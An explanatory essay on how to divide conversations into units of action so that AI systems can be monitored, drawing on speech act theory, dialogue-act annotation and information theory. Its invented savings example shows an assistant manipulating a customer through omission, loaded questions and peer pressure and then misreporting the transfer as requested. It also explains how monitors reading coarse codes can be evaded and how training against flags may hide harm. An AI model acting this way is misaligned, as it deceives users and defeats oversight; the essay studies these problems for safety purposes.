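# What counts as an action in a conversation when overseeing an AI

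## Why a conversation must be divided into actions before it can be overseen

People oversee an AI system by watching what it does and correcting it when it does harm. A trading program's actions are easy to identify because it places orders that someone can list. Actions in a conversation are harder to separate. A single reply may answer a question, leave out an awkward fact, flatter the reader and propose a purchase, and nothing in the text marks where one of these ends and the next begins. Anyone who wants to count, judge or change such conduct must first decide what counts as one piece of it, which is called the unit of action.

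A coding scheme is a rule for dividing a conversation into a sequence of such units. It is applied to the transcript, which is the full record of the conversation, including any tool calls. Tool calls are structured commands that an AI uses to operate software, for instance to send an email or run a program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, uses "transcript" in much the same way and distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of things at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor is a person or program that reads the transcript, coded or raw, and flags what may be harmful. Steering means changing what an AI does by acting on a chosen unit, through training, blocking or changes to the AI's internal activity.

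The turn, everything one party says before the other replies, is the obvious unit but an awkward one. Heeman's doctoral thesis on spoken dialogue, *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, argues that turns are too coarse because speakers often make several contributions in one. In one example, a speaker planning rail shipments says when a train will reach one town, asks whether to send its cars back to another, works out when they would arrive, and asks if that is the plan, all in a single turn. Software companies now use the word even more broadly. In OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for a tool that displays what AI agents did, a turn is a cycle of work, and one recorded turn contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls by three agents. Two overseers could therefore both report one harmful turn in a hundred while describing very different amounts of harm.

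### A saver and a growth fund

An invented conversation makes the problem concrete. An operator, meaning a company that offers an AI assistant to its own customers, has given the assistant access to customers' accounts and told it to favour a growth fund. A saver opens a chat. Without most of her replies, it runs like this:

1. The assistant asks the saver about her aims.
2. It says, truthfully, that the fund averaged 9% a year. It omits a 40% fall.
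3. It asks, "As you're behind on retirement, which growth fund suits you?"
4. It says that most people her age have switched.
5. It offers to move $10,000. She says "OK, I guess", and it issues the transfer.
6. It reports, "Done, as you asked."

These steps do not line up with turns. Both parties speak in step 5, and the transfer belongs to the same turn as the report in step 6, since the saver says nothing between them. The assistant took six turns but made only one tool call, so someone counting turns and an engineer counting tool calls would disagree about how many things it did.

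Researchers have defined an action in at least five ways. A speech act is something done by speaking, such as asserting, promising, requesting or consenting, so the offer is one action and the saver's hesitant "OK" is another. A dialogue act is a label from a fixed list for the function of an utterance. *FLUID* (2026), which deals with instructors guiding people through tasks, has eleven labels for what users say and a separate set for instructors. A latent action is a code that a model learns from data, without human labels, to represent what happens at a step. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) gives its model 128 such codes to choose from. A fourth definition treats each logged tool call as an action, so the action is the transfer, with its amount and destination. The fifth defines an action by its effect on the listener, such as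 that the saver now believes the fund is safer than it is, or that her money has moved.

The people who build these systems have never agreed on what "action" means either. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) surveys systems trained by reward and describes what counted as an action in each. For a question-answering system, it was an answer or a clarifying question. For a system that books restaurants, it was a dialogue act with its details filled in, and for a social chatbot, it was the whole response. A program that chose between such systems had "options" as its actions, each of which could cover many steps. These choices were reasonable for the builders, who wanted a unit that their system could learn to select. An overseer needs a unit for a different purpose and has no reason to expect that the builder's choice will suit it.

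### Every monitor has a scheme

Even if a good monitor reads the conversation directly, someone has to decide what text it receives and what its flag applies to, and those two decisions already make a coding scheme.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed monitor with unusually explicit rules about what it receives and what counts as one action. Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs commands on a user's computer, and the monitor allows or blocks the riskier commands before they run. The monitor receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but the system strips out the assistant's own prose and what the tools returned. If the assistant chains several commands together with &&, the whole chain is one action. This matters because a monitor that judged each command separately could allow a harmless-looking preparation and then a harmless-looking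 finish that together do harm.

Sometimes a technical limit determines how a conversation is divided. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a framework for screening AI agents, used ShieldGemma, a screening model that can take in only 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Full records were too long, so *AgentDoG* split each one into pairs of message and response, had ShieldGemma judge each pair separately, and called the whole record unsafe if any pair was. This method cannot detect harm that builds up over several exchanges if none of them is alarming alone.

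A monitor that reads the entire raw transcript and labels it "safe" or "unsafe" also has a scheme, with the whole conversation as its unit. This avoids cutting anything in the wrong place, but an overseer who sees the savings chat labeled "unsafe" still doesn't know whether to object to the missing 40%, the remark about her peers or the transfer.

### What the monitor is looking for

Manipulation is harder to describe than some other harms in conversation, such as moving money without permission, and it makes choosing the unit of action most difficult. It is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion works through that reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and as succeeding only if the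 evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as avoiding that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds problem cases for each. A definition that requires hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure that deceives nobody, and defining it as pressure leaves out quiet misdirection.

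Steps 2 and 4 of the savings conversation differ under these accounts. Step 4 appeals to the saver's wish to be like other people, which is mild pressure even if the statistic is true. Step 2, taken alone, states a true and relevant fact, as rational persuasion does. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting which true information to present might itself be manipulative. The assistant presented the 9% and left out the 40%, so any fault in step 2 lies in an omission that the transcript doesn't show.

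In an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) conceded that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation matters in theory but "is hard to sustain in practice", since one speaker often does both at once. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. El-Sayed and colleagues also observed that rational persuasion can do harm when information is incomplete. For example, someone may persuade you, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows about the child's allergy. The result resembles that of step 2, except that nobody was holding back the missing fact.

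An overseer therefore has to specify which harm the monitor should look for. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts the person's own deliberation. It causes outcome harm only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change and the change is bad for them. If the growth fund does well for thirty years, the saver may suffer no outcome harm, but the process harm was complete by step 4, before any money moved.

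### What a coded record cannot reveal

Suppose a monitor reads only the coded record of a transcript, and that record determines its verdict, however the monitor works. If two transcripts have the same code, the monitor must flag both or neither, even if only one contains harm. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of AI evaluation on this observation. It groups together the inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart, and any verdict the evaluator computes must be the same for every input in a group.

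A limit on accuracy follows. For each code, the best guess is whichever of harm and no harm is likelier given that code; statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier. No monitor that reads only f(T) makes fewer errors on average than this one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two-class problems in general that the best guess from processed data is never more accurate than the best guess from the raw data:

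min over g of P(g(f(T)) ≠ H) ≥ min over h of P(h(T) ≠ H)

Anyone who has the transcript can apply f and then g, so they can run any monitor that someone with only the codes can run, but the reverse is not true. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) traces the general principle to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments: adding noise to data cannot lower the best achievable risk, whatever the decision. The codes therefore can't allow better oversight than the transcript, even if the overseer considers a missed harm fifty times worse than a false alarm.

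An invented example shows how much the labels can limit a monitor's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations about savings are harmful, and that a scheme labels each step with terms such as "ask", "inform" and "offer". An assistant that mentions the 40% fall and one that omits it both receive "inform" at step 2. Suppose also that 80 harmful and 320 harmless conversations share the savings chat's label sequence, and that the monitor flags this sequence and lets the other 600 conversations pass. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations, a recall of 80%, and misses 20, a false-negative rate of 20%. Only 80 of its 400 flags are correct, a precision of 20%. It also flags 320 of the 900 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 36%.

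Replacing this monitor with a far more intelligent one would not change these figures, because the 400 records are identical. The new monitor could flag half of them at random, but it would then catch about half as much harm at the same precision. The Bayes classifier, which minimizes errors, would flag none of them, because a conversation with this code is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful. Flagging them makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

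We can refine the scheme by adding a mark for an assistant that cites a return without mentioning its known losses. Suppose this mark splits the 400 conversations into a group of 100 with 70 harmful ones and a group of 300 with 10. The table compares the options, and its last row shows the results if labellers get the new mark wrong one time in five.

| What the monitor flags | Harmful caught (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Precision | False-positive rate |
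|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole shared sequence | 80 | 320 | 20% | 36% |
| A random half of it | 40 | 160 | 20% | 18% |
| Only records with the new mark | 70 | 30 | 70% | 3% |
| The same, with one mark in five wrong | 58 | 82 | 41% | 9% |

Adding monitors does not overcome the limit if they all read the same codes. Mahran proves that an added monitor improves a group's ability to tell cases apart only when it distinguishes some pair that all the others merge. A vote among ten models may correct careless errors, but if all ten read "inform", none of them can detect the missing 40%. Summaries cause the same problem, and chains of AI agents produce many of them. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) shows that when case records pass from one agent to the next, an ordinary summarising step leaves a verifier who reads the later record unable to tell some materially different cases apart.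 Critics and final decision-makers later in the chain cannot restore the lost information.

The figures above also depend on the AI's behavior staying the same. Mahran points out that when a monitor cannot tell a group of outputs apart, an AI can choose any of them without the monitor noticing. If a company trains its assistant to avoid flags, and the flags depend only on codes, the training gives the assistant no reason to avoid harmful outputs whose code isn't flagged, so harm could well become concentrated in those codes.

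None of this means that a scheme should keep everything. In information theory, I(X;Y) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the loss from coding is exactly

I(H;T) − I(H;f(T)) = I(H;T | f(T))

The right-hand side is how much more someone who already knew the code could learn about harm from the transcript. When it is zero, the scheme has lost no information about harm, however much text it discarded. For example, a scheme for spotting unauthorised transfers can drop every pleasantry. But nobody can confirm that the value is zero from the coded record alone; they have to go back and read transcripts.

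### When less text helps

The limit applies even to the best possible monitor, and real monitors perform worse. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which studies monitors that read an AI's written reasoning, distinguishes the two by defining an ideal and an approximate version of each monitor. Coding a conversation into actions can help real monitors perform closer to the ideal.

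Turgeman and Tirer prove this in a simple setting. Their data are two overlapping clouds of points in many dimensions. Their classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from a limited number of labelled examples, then assigns each new point to the nearer centre. When both classes supply equally many examples, projecting the points into fewer dimensions while preserving the distance between the true centres lowers the classifier's approximate error for any finite number of examples. The discarded dimensions contain only noise, so removing them means that errors in the estimated centres cause fewer misclassifications. The advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows. The theorem therefore supports coding for a monitor with limited training, provided the scheme keeps the information that separates harm from its absence, which an "inform" label for step 2 does not.

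Anthropic saw something similar in practice. When its engineers also gave the Claude Code monitor the assistant's prose and the tool results, the monitor did worse on a set of real cases in which the assistant had overstepped. They suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the assistant less room to persuade the monitor. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The set held only 52 cases, so the ranking is suggestive. The explanation is plausible, but it applies specifically to rash commands, where the assistant's prose is mostly a distraction. In the savings conversation, the same filter would reduce steps 1 to 4 to the saver's own replies, so the monitor would see only a customer who said "OK, I guess" and a transfer that matches.

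Dividing a conversation more finely also makes it more expensive to review. Anthropic's guide to testing agents calls human grading the gold standard but lists it as expensive and slow. Using a model instead replaces the cost of human graders with the cost of running the model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had a model score each exchange between user and chatbot separately, and the average of those scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations. This may be enough for someone who only wants an overall score. But the method misses how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones, and the researchers note that rescoring each exchange with its history attached would require substantially more model calls on long texts.

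### Three tests for a unit

To find out whether the unit shows the harm, an overseer takes harmful and harmless conversations that closely resemble each other and checks whether their coded records differ. The savings chat, for example, should be compared with one in which an adviser recommends the same fund and moves the same $10,000 but mentions the 40% fall. Distinguishing the savings chat from a weather report is not a meaningful test of a scheme.

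People must also be able to apply the unit reliably, because the table shows that labelling errors quickly cancel the gain from a finer scheme. Annotators often disagree even on coarse judgements. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of annotators label 160 four-turn records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and the two members of a pair agreed on 128, or 80%. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, because people who label at random agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It equals (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6 if both annotators call half the records unsafe. If both call only a tenth of them unsafe, the agreement expected by chance is 82%, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The second case is the greater concern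 because harm is rare in most real traffic.

The last test of a unit is whether an overseer can use it to change the assistant's conduct. One way to do this is easy with a transfer command, because software can hold the command until someone approves it, as the Claude Code monitor does with risky commands. The saver's false impression of the fund can't be held this way, because it has already formed by the time anyone could measure it. An overseer could still train the assistant on such measurements afterward, or train it to mention losses whenever it cites gains. This training might remove the manipulation or only move it into wording that the chosen unit doesn't capture, depending on what the unit treats as the same.

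## Actions as speech acts

An assistant that learns to avoid one wording can usually find another, so an overseer has reason to want a unit that doesn't depend on wording. "Shall I move the $10,000?" and "Say the word and I'll switch you over" are the same offer in different words. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin built a theory around this sameness in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He noticed that someone who says "I promise" or "I bet you sixpence" is making a promise or a bet, not describing one, and he came to think that all speech is action in this way.

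Austin distinguished three layers of an utterance. The locutionary act is saying particular words with a particular meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or offering. The perlocutionary effect is what the utterance brings about in the listener, such as fear, belief or a purchase. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Can you pass the salt?" The locution is those words in that order, the illocution is a request, and the perlocutionary effects include the arrival of the salt. The speaker has made a request even if nobody passes the salt.

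An utterance performs its act only under certain conditions, which Austin called felicity conditions. There must be an accepted procedure, and the right people must carry it out correctly, completely and in the right circumstances. Otherwise the act misfires, as when a wedding guest says "I now pronounce you married" and nobody is married as a result. An insincere speaker abuses the procedure but still performs the act. Someone who promises with no intention of delivering has still made a promise, and the other person can complain.

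John Searle, who had studied under Austin, later sorted illocutionary acts into five classes. The examples here come from an imaginary investment chat.

| Class | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Commits to something being true | "The fund averaged 9% a year." |
| Directive | Tries to get the listener to do something | "Tell me when you hope to retire." |
| Commissive | Commits to a future action | "I'll send you the report tonight." |
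| Expressive | Expresses a state of mind | "I'm sorry about the delay." |
| Declaration | Makes something so by saying it, with the authority to do so | "I hereby close this account." |

Questions are directives, because they try to get the listener to answer.

### Who answers for what

The best reason for an overseer to record speech acts is that doing so also records the obligations they create. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that if you tell a friend the sun is shining and it isn't, you owe that friend an apology or an excuse that you don't owe to strangers. A promise also creates an obligation to the person it is made to, and a request obliges the listener to comply or give a reason for refusing. The overseer can therefore learn who owes what to whom from the illocutionary act, but not from the words alone or from effects such as a changed bank balance.

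The last step of the savings conversation shows how useful this can be. The assistant reports, "Done, as you asked," but the saver had only accepted its offer to move the money, so the record contains no directive from her to transfer it. If she complains a year later, it will matter a good deal who proposed the move.

With a chatbot, though, it is harder to say who bears the obligation. A common answer is that the chatbot speaks as a proxy for a company. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. He then imagines a future Alexa that, after a year of learning from its owner, wrongly says that the sun is shining. Amazon could not have predicted or controlled that remark, it warned buyers about early mistakes, and the device isn't defective. Nobody at the company seems to owe the owner an apology, and the device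 doesn't seem able to owe one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or admit that we have no words for what they do, and he prefers to broaden the notion.

The argument relies heavily on the warning and the continued learning. Neither would excuse the operator in the savings conversation, because the assistant favoured the growth fund as the operator had instructed. Löhr himself holds companies responsible for racist remarks and for errors that persist after the learning period. His argument for a gap is more convincing when a general-purpose chatbot makes an isolated false statement. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that such conversations usually have no clear "principal", the person or body on whose behalf the machine speaks. They contrast this with an imagined police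 system whose fines the department endorses in advance. The savings assistant is much more like the police system.

### Whether a language model can assert anything

Some philosophers would say that the assistant has performed no speech acts, because speaking is a kind of acting, acting requires intentions, and language models have none. Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann among those who hold this view. If they are right, a chatbot's wrong answer is a fault like a watch running slow, since neither the chatbot nor the watch can mislead anyone on purpose.

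Williams and Bayne set out three further objections: that chatbots don't understand their words, that they can't reason about listeners' minds, and that the norms of assertion don't bind them. The last draws on Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that a speaker must be open to sanction. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since people rate their answers and training adjusts the chatbots accordingly. But they fail the third if they have no interests that could be harmed. Butlin and Viebahn compare them to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, which nobody would say makes assertions. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that a theory of mind is a causal theory, so language models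 can't have one because they can't learn causal relations.

Williams and Bayne think defenders of these objections conclude too much from them. Chatbots switch between stating, joking and storytelling, and they can defend or retract what they have said. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true, and they could make the models treat false statements as true by shifting that activity. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. They call this proto-assertion, a step on the way to asserting.

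This seems right about the capacities, which come in degrees, but it is less helpful about the obligations. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a promise "in part", and someone who has been relying on the promise will probably agree.

An overseer can mostly leave the dispute open. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that we may call a model's output "quasi-assertion" if we like, because the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how listeners get knowledge from it. It quotes the question of why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Similarly, the saver forms the same beliefs about the fund whether a person or a program tells her about the 9%. An overseer can code an utterance by what it counts as for a competent listener, without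 deciding whether the model meant it. Whether the model meant it matters only if someone needs to know whether the assistant lied, since a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

### Software agents with explicit speech acts

In the 1990s, engineers who wanted programs from different companies to negotiate and trade with each other used speech act theory to design the messages. In KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, one program could send another a message marked "tell", with the content "raining". A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, then produced FIPA-ACL, with message types such as "inform", "request", "agree" and "propose". The sender labelled each message with its illocutionary act, so nobody had to infer the act from the content.

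It was hard to say what a label committed a program to. Under the FIPA standard, a program that sent "inform" was supposed to believe the content. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) explains why this was unworkable. Anyone can check a message's grammar, but checking whether its sender respects the meaning of "inform" requires finding out what the sender believes, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of that kind to a program. *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) calls a meaning verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether a program conformed to it. Bordini and co-authors (2011) still wrote that a satisfactory account of agent communication languages was extremely difficult to give.

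Wooldridge's own remedy was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined by a program's states:

program i knows φ in state u if and only if φ is true in every state v that i cannot tell apart from u

Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to a program if its memory and its position in its code are the same in both. Suppose a booking program tells a customer that seat 12 is free. It has used "inform" properly if seat 12 is free in every state indistinguishable from the current one. Someone with the code can prove this or find a counterexample. The definition is precise, but it requires a formal model of the program and its surroundings. A language model has far too many internal states to list, and an outside auditor may have no access to them.

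Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, took meaning out of the program's mind altogether. In his notation, C(x, y, p) says that x is committed to y that p holds. When x informs y that p, x takes on three commitments:

- C(x, y, p): that p is true.
- C(x, y, x believes p): that x is sincere.
- A commitment to the wider group that x has reason to know p.

These commitments exist whatever x privately thinks. In an auction, raising your hand counts as a bid even if you meant to wave to a friend, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge on your card. Singh concedes that agents in an open system can't safely determine whether another agent is sincere, so breaches of the second commitment will often go unnoticed. But anyone with the relevant facts can check whether p is true.

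This is a good answer to the objection about belief, and it suits language models well, but it doesn't yet help the saver. When the assistant said that the fund averaged 9% a year, it (or its operator) became committed to that figure, and an auditor who looks up the fund's history will find that the figure is correct.

Singh's framework offers a repair through metacommitments, rules that govern the commitments of everyone in a group. An investment firm could adopt the rule that whoever quotes a return to a customer must also disclose the largest loss. The assistant's silence about the 40% fall would then break a commitment, and a coder who knew the rule could mark the breach. This is probably the most useful form of the speech act view for an overseer, although it covers only omissions that someone thought to write a rule about.

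### Acts that work only if nobody notices

Manipulation raises a deeper problem, which starts with what Austin called uptake, the listener's recognition of which illocutionary act the speaker is performing. If I shout "The ice is thin!" and you take it for a line from a song, I haven't managed to warn you. H. P. Grice made recognition central to his account of meaning. As Williams and Bayne summarise it, a speaker who asserts something intends the listener to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. P. F. Strawson concluded in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) that the intentions behind an illocutionary act are open, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to see them. He distinguished this from insinuation, where the speaker wants the listener only to suspect the intention.

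Much manipulation works only if the listener doesn't see the intention behind it. A salesman who invents a deadline needs the customer to worry about the deadline and not about why he mentioned it. Austin's word "hereby" shows how this differs from a warning. "I hereby warn you that this fund can fall" works as a warning, but "I hereby lull you into forgetting that this fund can fall" defeats itself by announcing the intention. If an illocutionary act needs uptake, and this sort of influence fails once the listener recognises it, then the influence can't be an illocutionary act. It accompanies some other act, such as a statement or a question. A coder may therefore label every illocutionary act in a transcript correctly without recording the manipulation.

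Such a coder misses what Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), called covert collateral acts, which a speaker performs alongside ordinary speech with an intention the listener is not meant to recognise. Innuendo was one of their examples. Jennifer Saul (2018), writing on political dogwhistles, defined a covert perlocutionary act as one that fails if the audience recognises that the speaker intended its effect. She used the example of a television advertisement from the 1988 US presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. The advertisement never mentioned race, yet it strengthened the link between voters' racial resentment and their choice of candidate. The link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist.

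Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that theories in Grice's tradition make assumptions about human speakers that fit predictive systems badly. That is fair, but it doesn't vindicate the coder. Saul noted that people can pass on a dogwhistle without realising what it does, so not every speaker has to intend the effect. The listener does have to miss it, and the listener here, the saver, is a person whatever the assistant is.

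Presupposition is the easiest of these devices to find in a text. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis compared conversation to a game with a running score, which includes whatever the participants currently take for granted. If someone says something that makes sense only if P is true, and nobody objects, P becomes part of the score. Lewis called this accommodation. No one has asserted P or given reasons for it, and the listener may accept it without considering it.

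Here is the savings conversation in Searle's classes:

| Step | Illocutionary act | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant asks about the saver's aims | Directive |
| 2 | It states the 9% return | Representative |
| 3 | It asks which growth fund suits her | Directive |
| 4 | It states what others her age have done | Representative |
| 5 | It offers to move $10,000, and she accepts | Commissive, commissive |
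| 6 | It reports the transfer | Representative |

A scrupulous adviser could produce the same column of labels. The transfer appears in it only through the offer and the report. The label "accepts" is also a generous reading of "OK, I guess", which a permission classifier might not classify as consent.

At step 3 the assistant asks, "As you're behind on retirement, which growth fund suits you?" The label records a question, but to answer it in the ordinary way, the saver has to go along with two claims the assistant slipped in: that she is behind, and that some growth fund suits her. She came to find out whether the second is true. At step 2, the label "representative" doesn't show the omission any more than "inform" did. Disclosing the 40% fall would add one more "representative" label, but so would mentioning the fund's address.

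There are two decent defences of speech act theory. First, plenty of manipulation is overt. Threats and guilt trips work in the open, and a threat only frightens people who recognise it, so the theory handles these cases well. Second, a listener can challenge a hidden presupposition, which the philosopher Rae Langton has discussed as "blocking". Asking "Wait, who says I'm behind?" makes the presupposition explicit and makes the speaker defend it.

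An overseer can do the same after the fact by recoding step 3 as two assertions followed by a question. Singh's commitments then apply to both assertions, and someone can ask what evidence the assistant had for them. This fixes the problem with step 3, but it takes extra work, and coders won't always agree on what a sentence presupposes. Recoding doesn't help with step 2, because an omission has no words to recode.

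### Two attempts to use the theory

Corvi and colleagues applied Austin's distinctions to representational harms, which arise when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a social group. They argue that researchers had used "harm" both for what a system does and for what follows from it. They classify the system's behaviour as an illocutionary act and the harm as a perlocutionary effect, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. They divide stereotyping, demeaning and erasing acts into 36 more specific patterns, such as denying that a group exists or comparing its members to children.

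Corvi and colleagues tested their conceptual scheme by re-sorting three earlier taxonomies. One of these, by Blodgett, listed "lack of public participation" beside stereotyping and erasure. Corvi and colleagues usefully reclassify it as an effect, which nobody can measure by reading a system's outputs, and suggest studying people's behaviour over time instead. They did not report how reliably annotators could apply the scheme's 36 patterns.

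Corvi and colleagues give an example of a loaded question, like the saver's, in "Why are [social group] always whining?" In Searle's classes this is a directive, like "What time is it?" Their taxonomy classes it as a dehumanising act because it attributes a childlike trait to the group. It can do so because someone wrote a pattern for what such questions presuppose. A similar list of patterns for financial advice might include "treats the customer's need for the product as settled". Searle's five classes would be of little help in writing that list, which would mostly have to come from people who know how products get sold.

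Corvi and colleagues also count entrenchment as an effect that occurs as soon as the text is output, before anyone's beliefs have changed. This lets an overseer find harm by reading the text alone, but it comes close to making the claim of harm true by definition. Finding out whether the output changes anyone still requires measuring its effects on people.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) applies Searle's classes to 34,882 utterances by AI agents playing a text version of Among Us. In this game, a few secret impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, without being caught. The agents all ran on the language model Llama 3.2 and played 1,100 games, with four to eight agents in each. When someone found a body or called a meeting, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject. Another model, Gemini,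 sorted the utterances into Searle's classes and separately labelled the deceptive ones.

About 98% of the utterances were labeled directives. Impostors used representatives, such as denials and alibis, more often than crewmates did, at 1.7% of their utterances against 0.5%. The difference is statistically significant but of little practical use, because a monitor that flagged every representative would miss 98.3% of what the impostors said. The deception labels were more informative. Of the deceptive utterances, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or hedged talk that misleads without being false, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Milkowski and Weninger's example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Under Searle's scheme, that would be a representative, as would an honest witness's report. None of the types of deception reliably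 predicted who won.

The 98% figure deserves some suspicion. Two people labelled a sample of 50 utterances and agreed on 72% of them. In each of the 14 disagreements, at least one person must have chosen something other than "directive", so at least 14 of their 100 labels were not directives. In three runs over the full set, Gemini gave the same label every time to only 40.9% of utterances. By the same reasoning, at least about a fifth of the labels from those runs must have been something other than "directive". A majority vote across the runs could still yield 98%, but it would hide how often the labels differed between runs. Milkowski and Weninger describe the variation as minor, which is hard to accept.

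Part of the problem may be that each utterance received a single label. "I saw Red in Storage, so let's vote Red out" both reports a fact and urges a vote, so a coder who must choose one class could defend either. For these agents at least, the classifier labeled how an utterance misled more consistently than which of Searle's acts it performed. Over three runs, the deception labels were identical for 87.2% of utterances, with a kappa of 0.83.

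## Actions as labelled conversational moves

One problem with the Among Us scheme was that each utterance could have only one label. Computational linguists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they began turning speech act theory into labels that trained people could apply to thousands of lines of talk. They called the labelled unit a dialogue act. To make the labels usable, they had to decide where one act ends and the next begins, and what to do when a single sentence performs several.

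### From turns to labels

*Draft of DAMSL* (Allen and Core, 1997) sets out one of the best-known schemes, Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers. Annotators split each turn into utterances according to what the speaker meant to do, then label each utterance separately on several dimensions. One is whether the utterance is intelligible and complete. Another is whether it is about the task, how to do the task, or only keeping the conversation going. A third, forward-looking function, is how the utterance affects later talk, for example by making a claim, requesting something or committing the speaker to do something. A fourth, backward-looking function, is how it responds to earlier talk, for example by accepting a proposal.

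Because the choices are separate, one utterance can carry several labels. In one of Allen and Core's examples, two people are furnishing a room, and one says she has a red sofa for $150 or a blue one for $200. This is an "Assert", because she is trying to change what her partner believes, and also an "Open-option", because she suggests possible purchases without pressing for either. If she had said "Let's take the red one", the label would have been "Action-directive".

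DAMSL had its largest early trial on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) describes how eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 conversations, taking about half an hour per five-minute call. The average call had 144 turns but 271 utterances. The students used about 220 combinations of labels, 130 of them fewer than ten times each, so the team merged the combinations into 42 classes.

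*Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, by Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, includes a fragment from these calls in which one speaker asks whether the other is in college. The reply, "Yeah, it's my last year", is split into two utterances, a "Yes-answer" and a "Statement". Across the collection, plain statements made up 36% of utterances, murmurs such as "uh-huh" 19% and opinions 13%. The students agreed on 84% of labels, a kappa of 0.80.

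Jurafsky and colleagues wanted to help speech recognition software predict the next word, so they favoured classes with distinctive wording that coders could identify reliably, which probably raised the kappa. Offers, options and commitments together account for only 109 of the 197,489 utterances they counted and share one class, but an overseer has different priorities. In the savings conversation, the offer to move $10,000 is the most consequential thing the assistant says.

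The international standard, ISO 24617-2, is more elaborate. ISO published the second edition, *Language resource management*, in 2020 and confirmed it as current in 2026. According to DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2*, an annotator marks the speaker, the addressee, the stretch of talk that expresses the act, the act's communicative function and its dimension, which is the aspect of the conversation it deals with. "Um, yes" can keep the floor in one dimension and answer a question in another. Annotators can also add qualifiers, such as how certain the speaker sounds, and record links between acts, such as one act motivating another.

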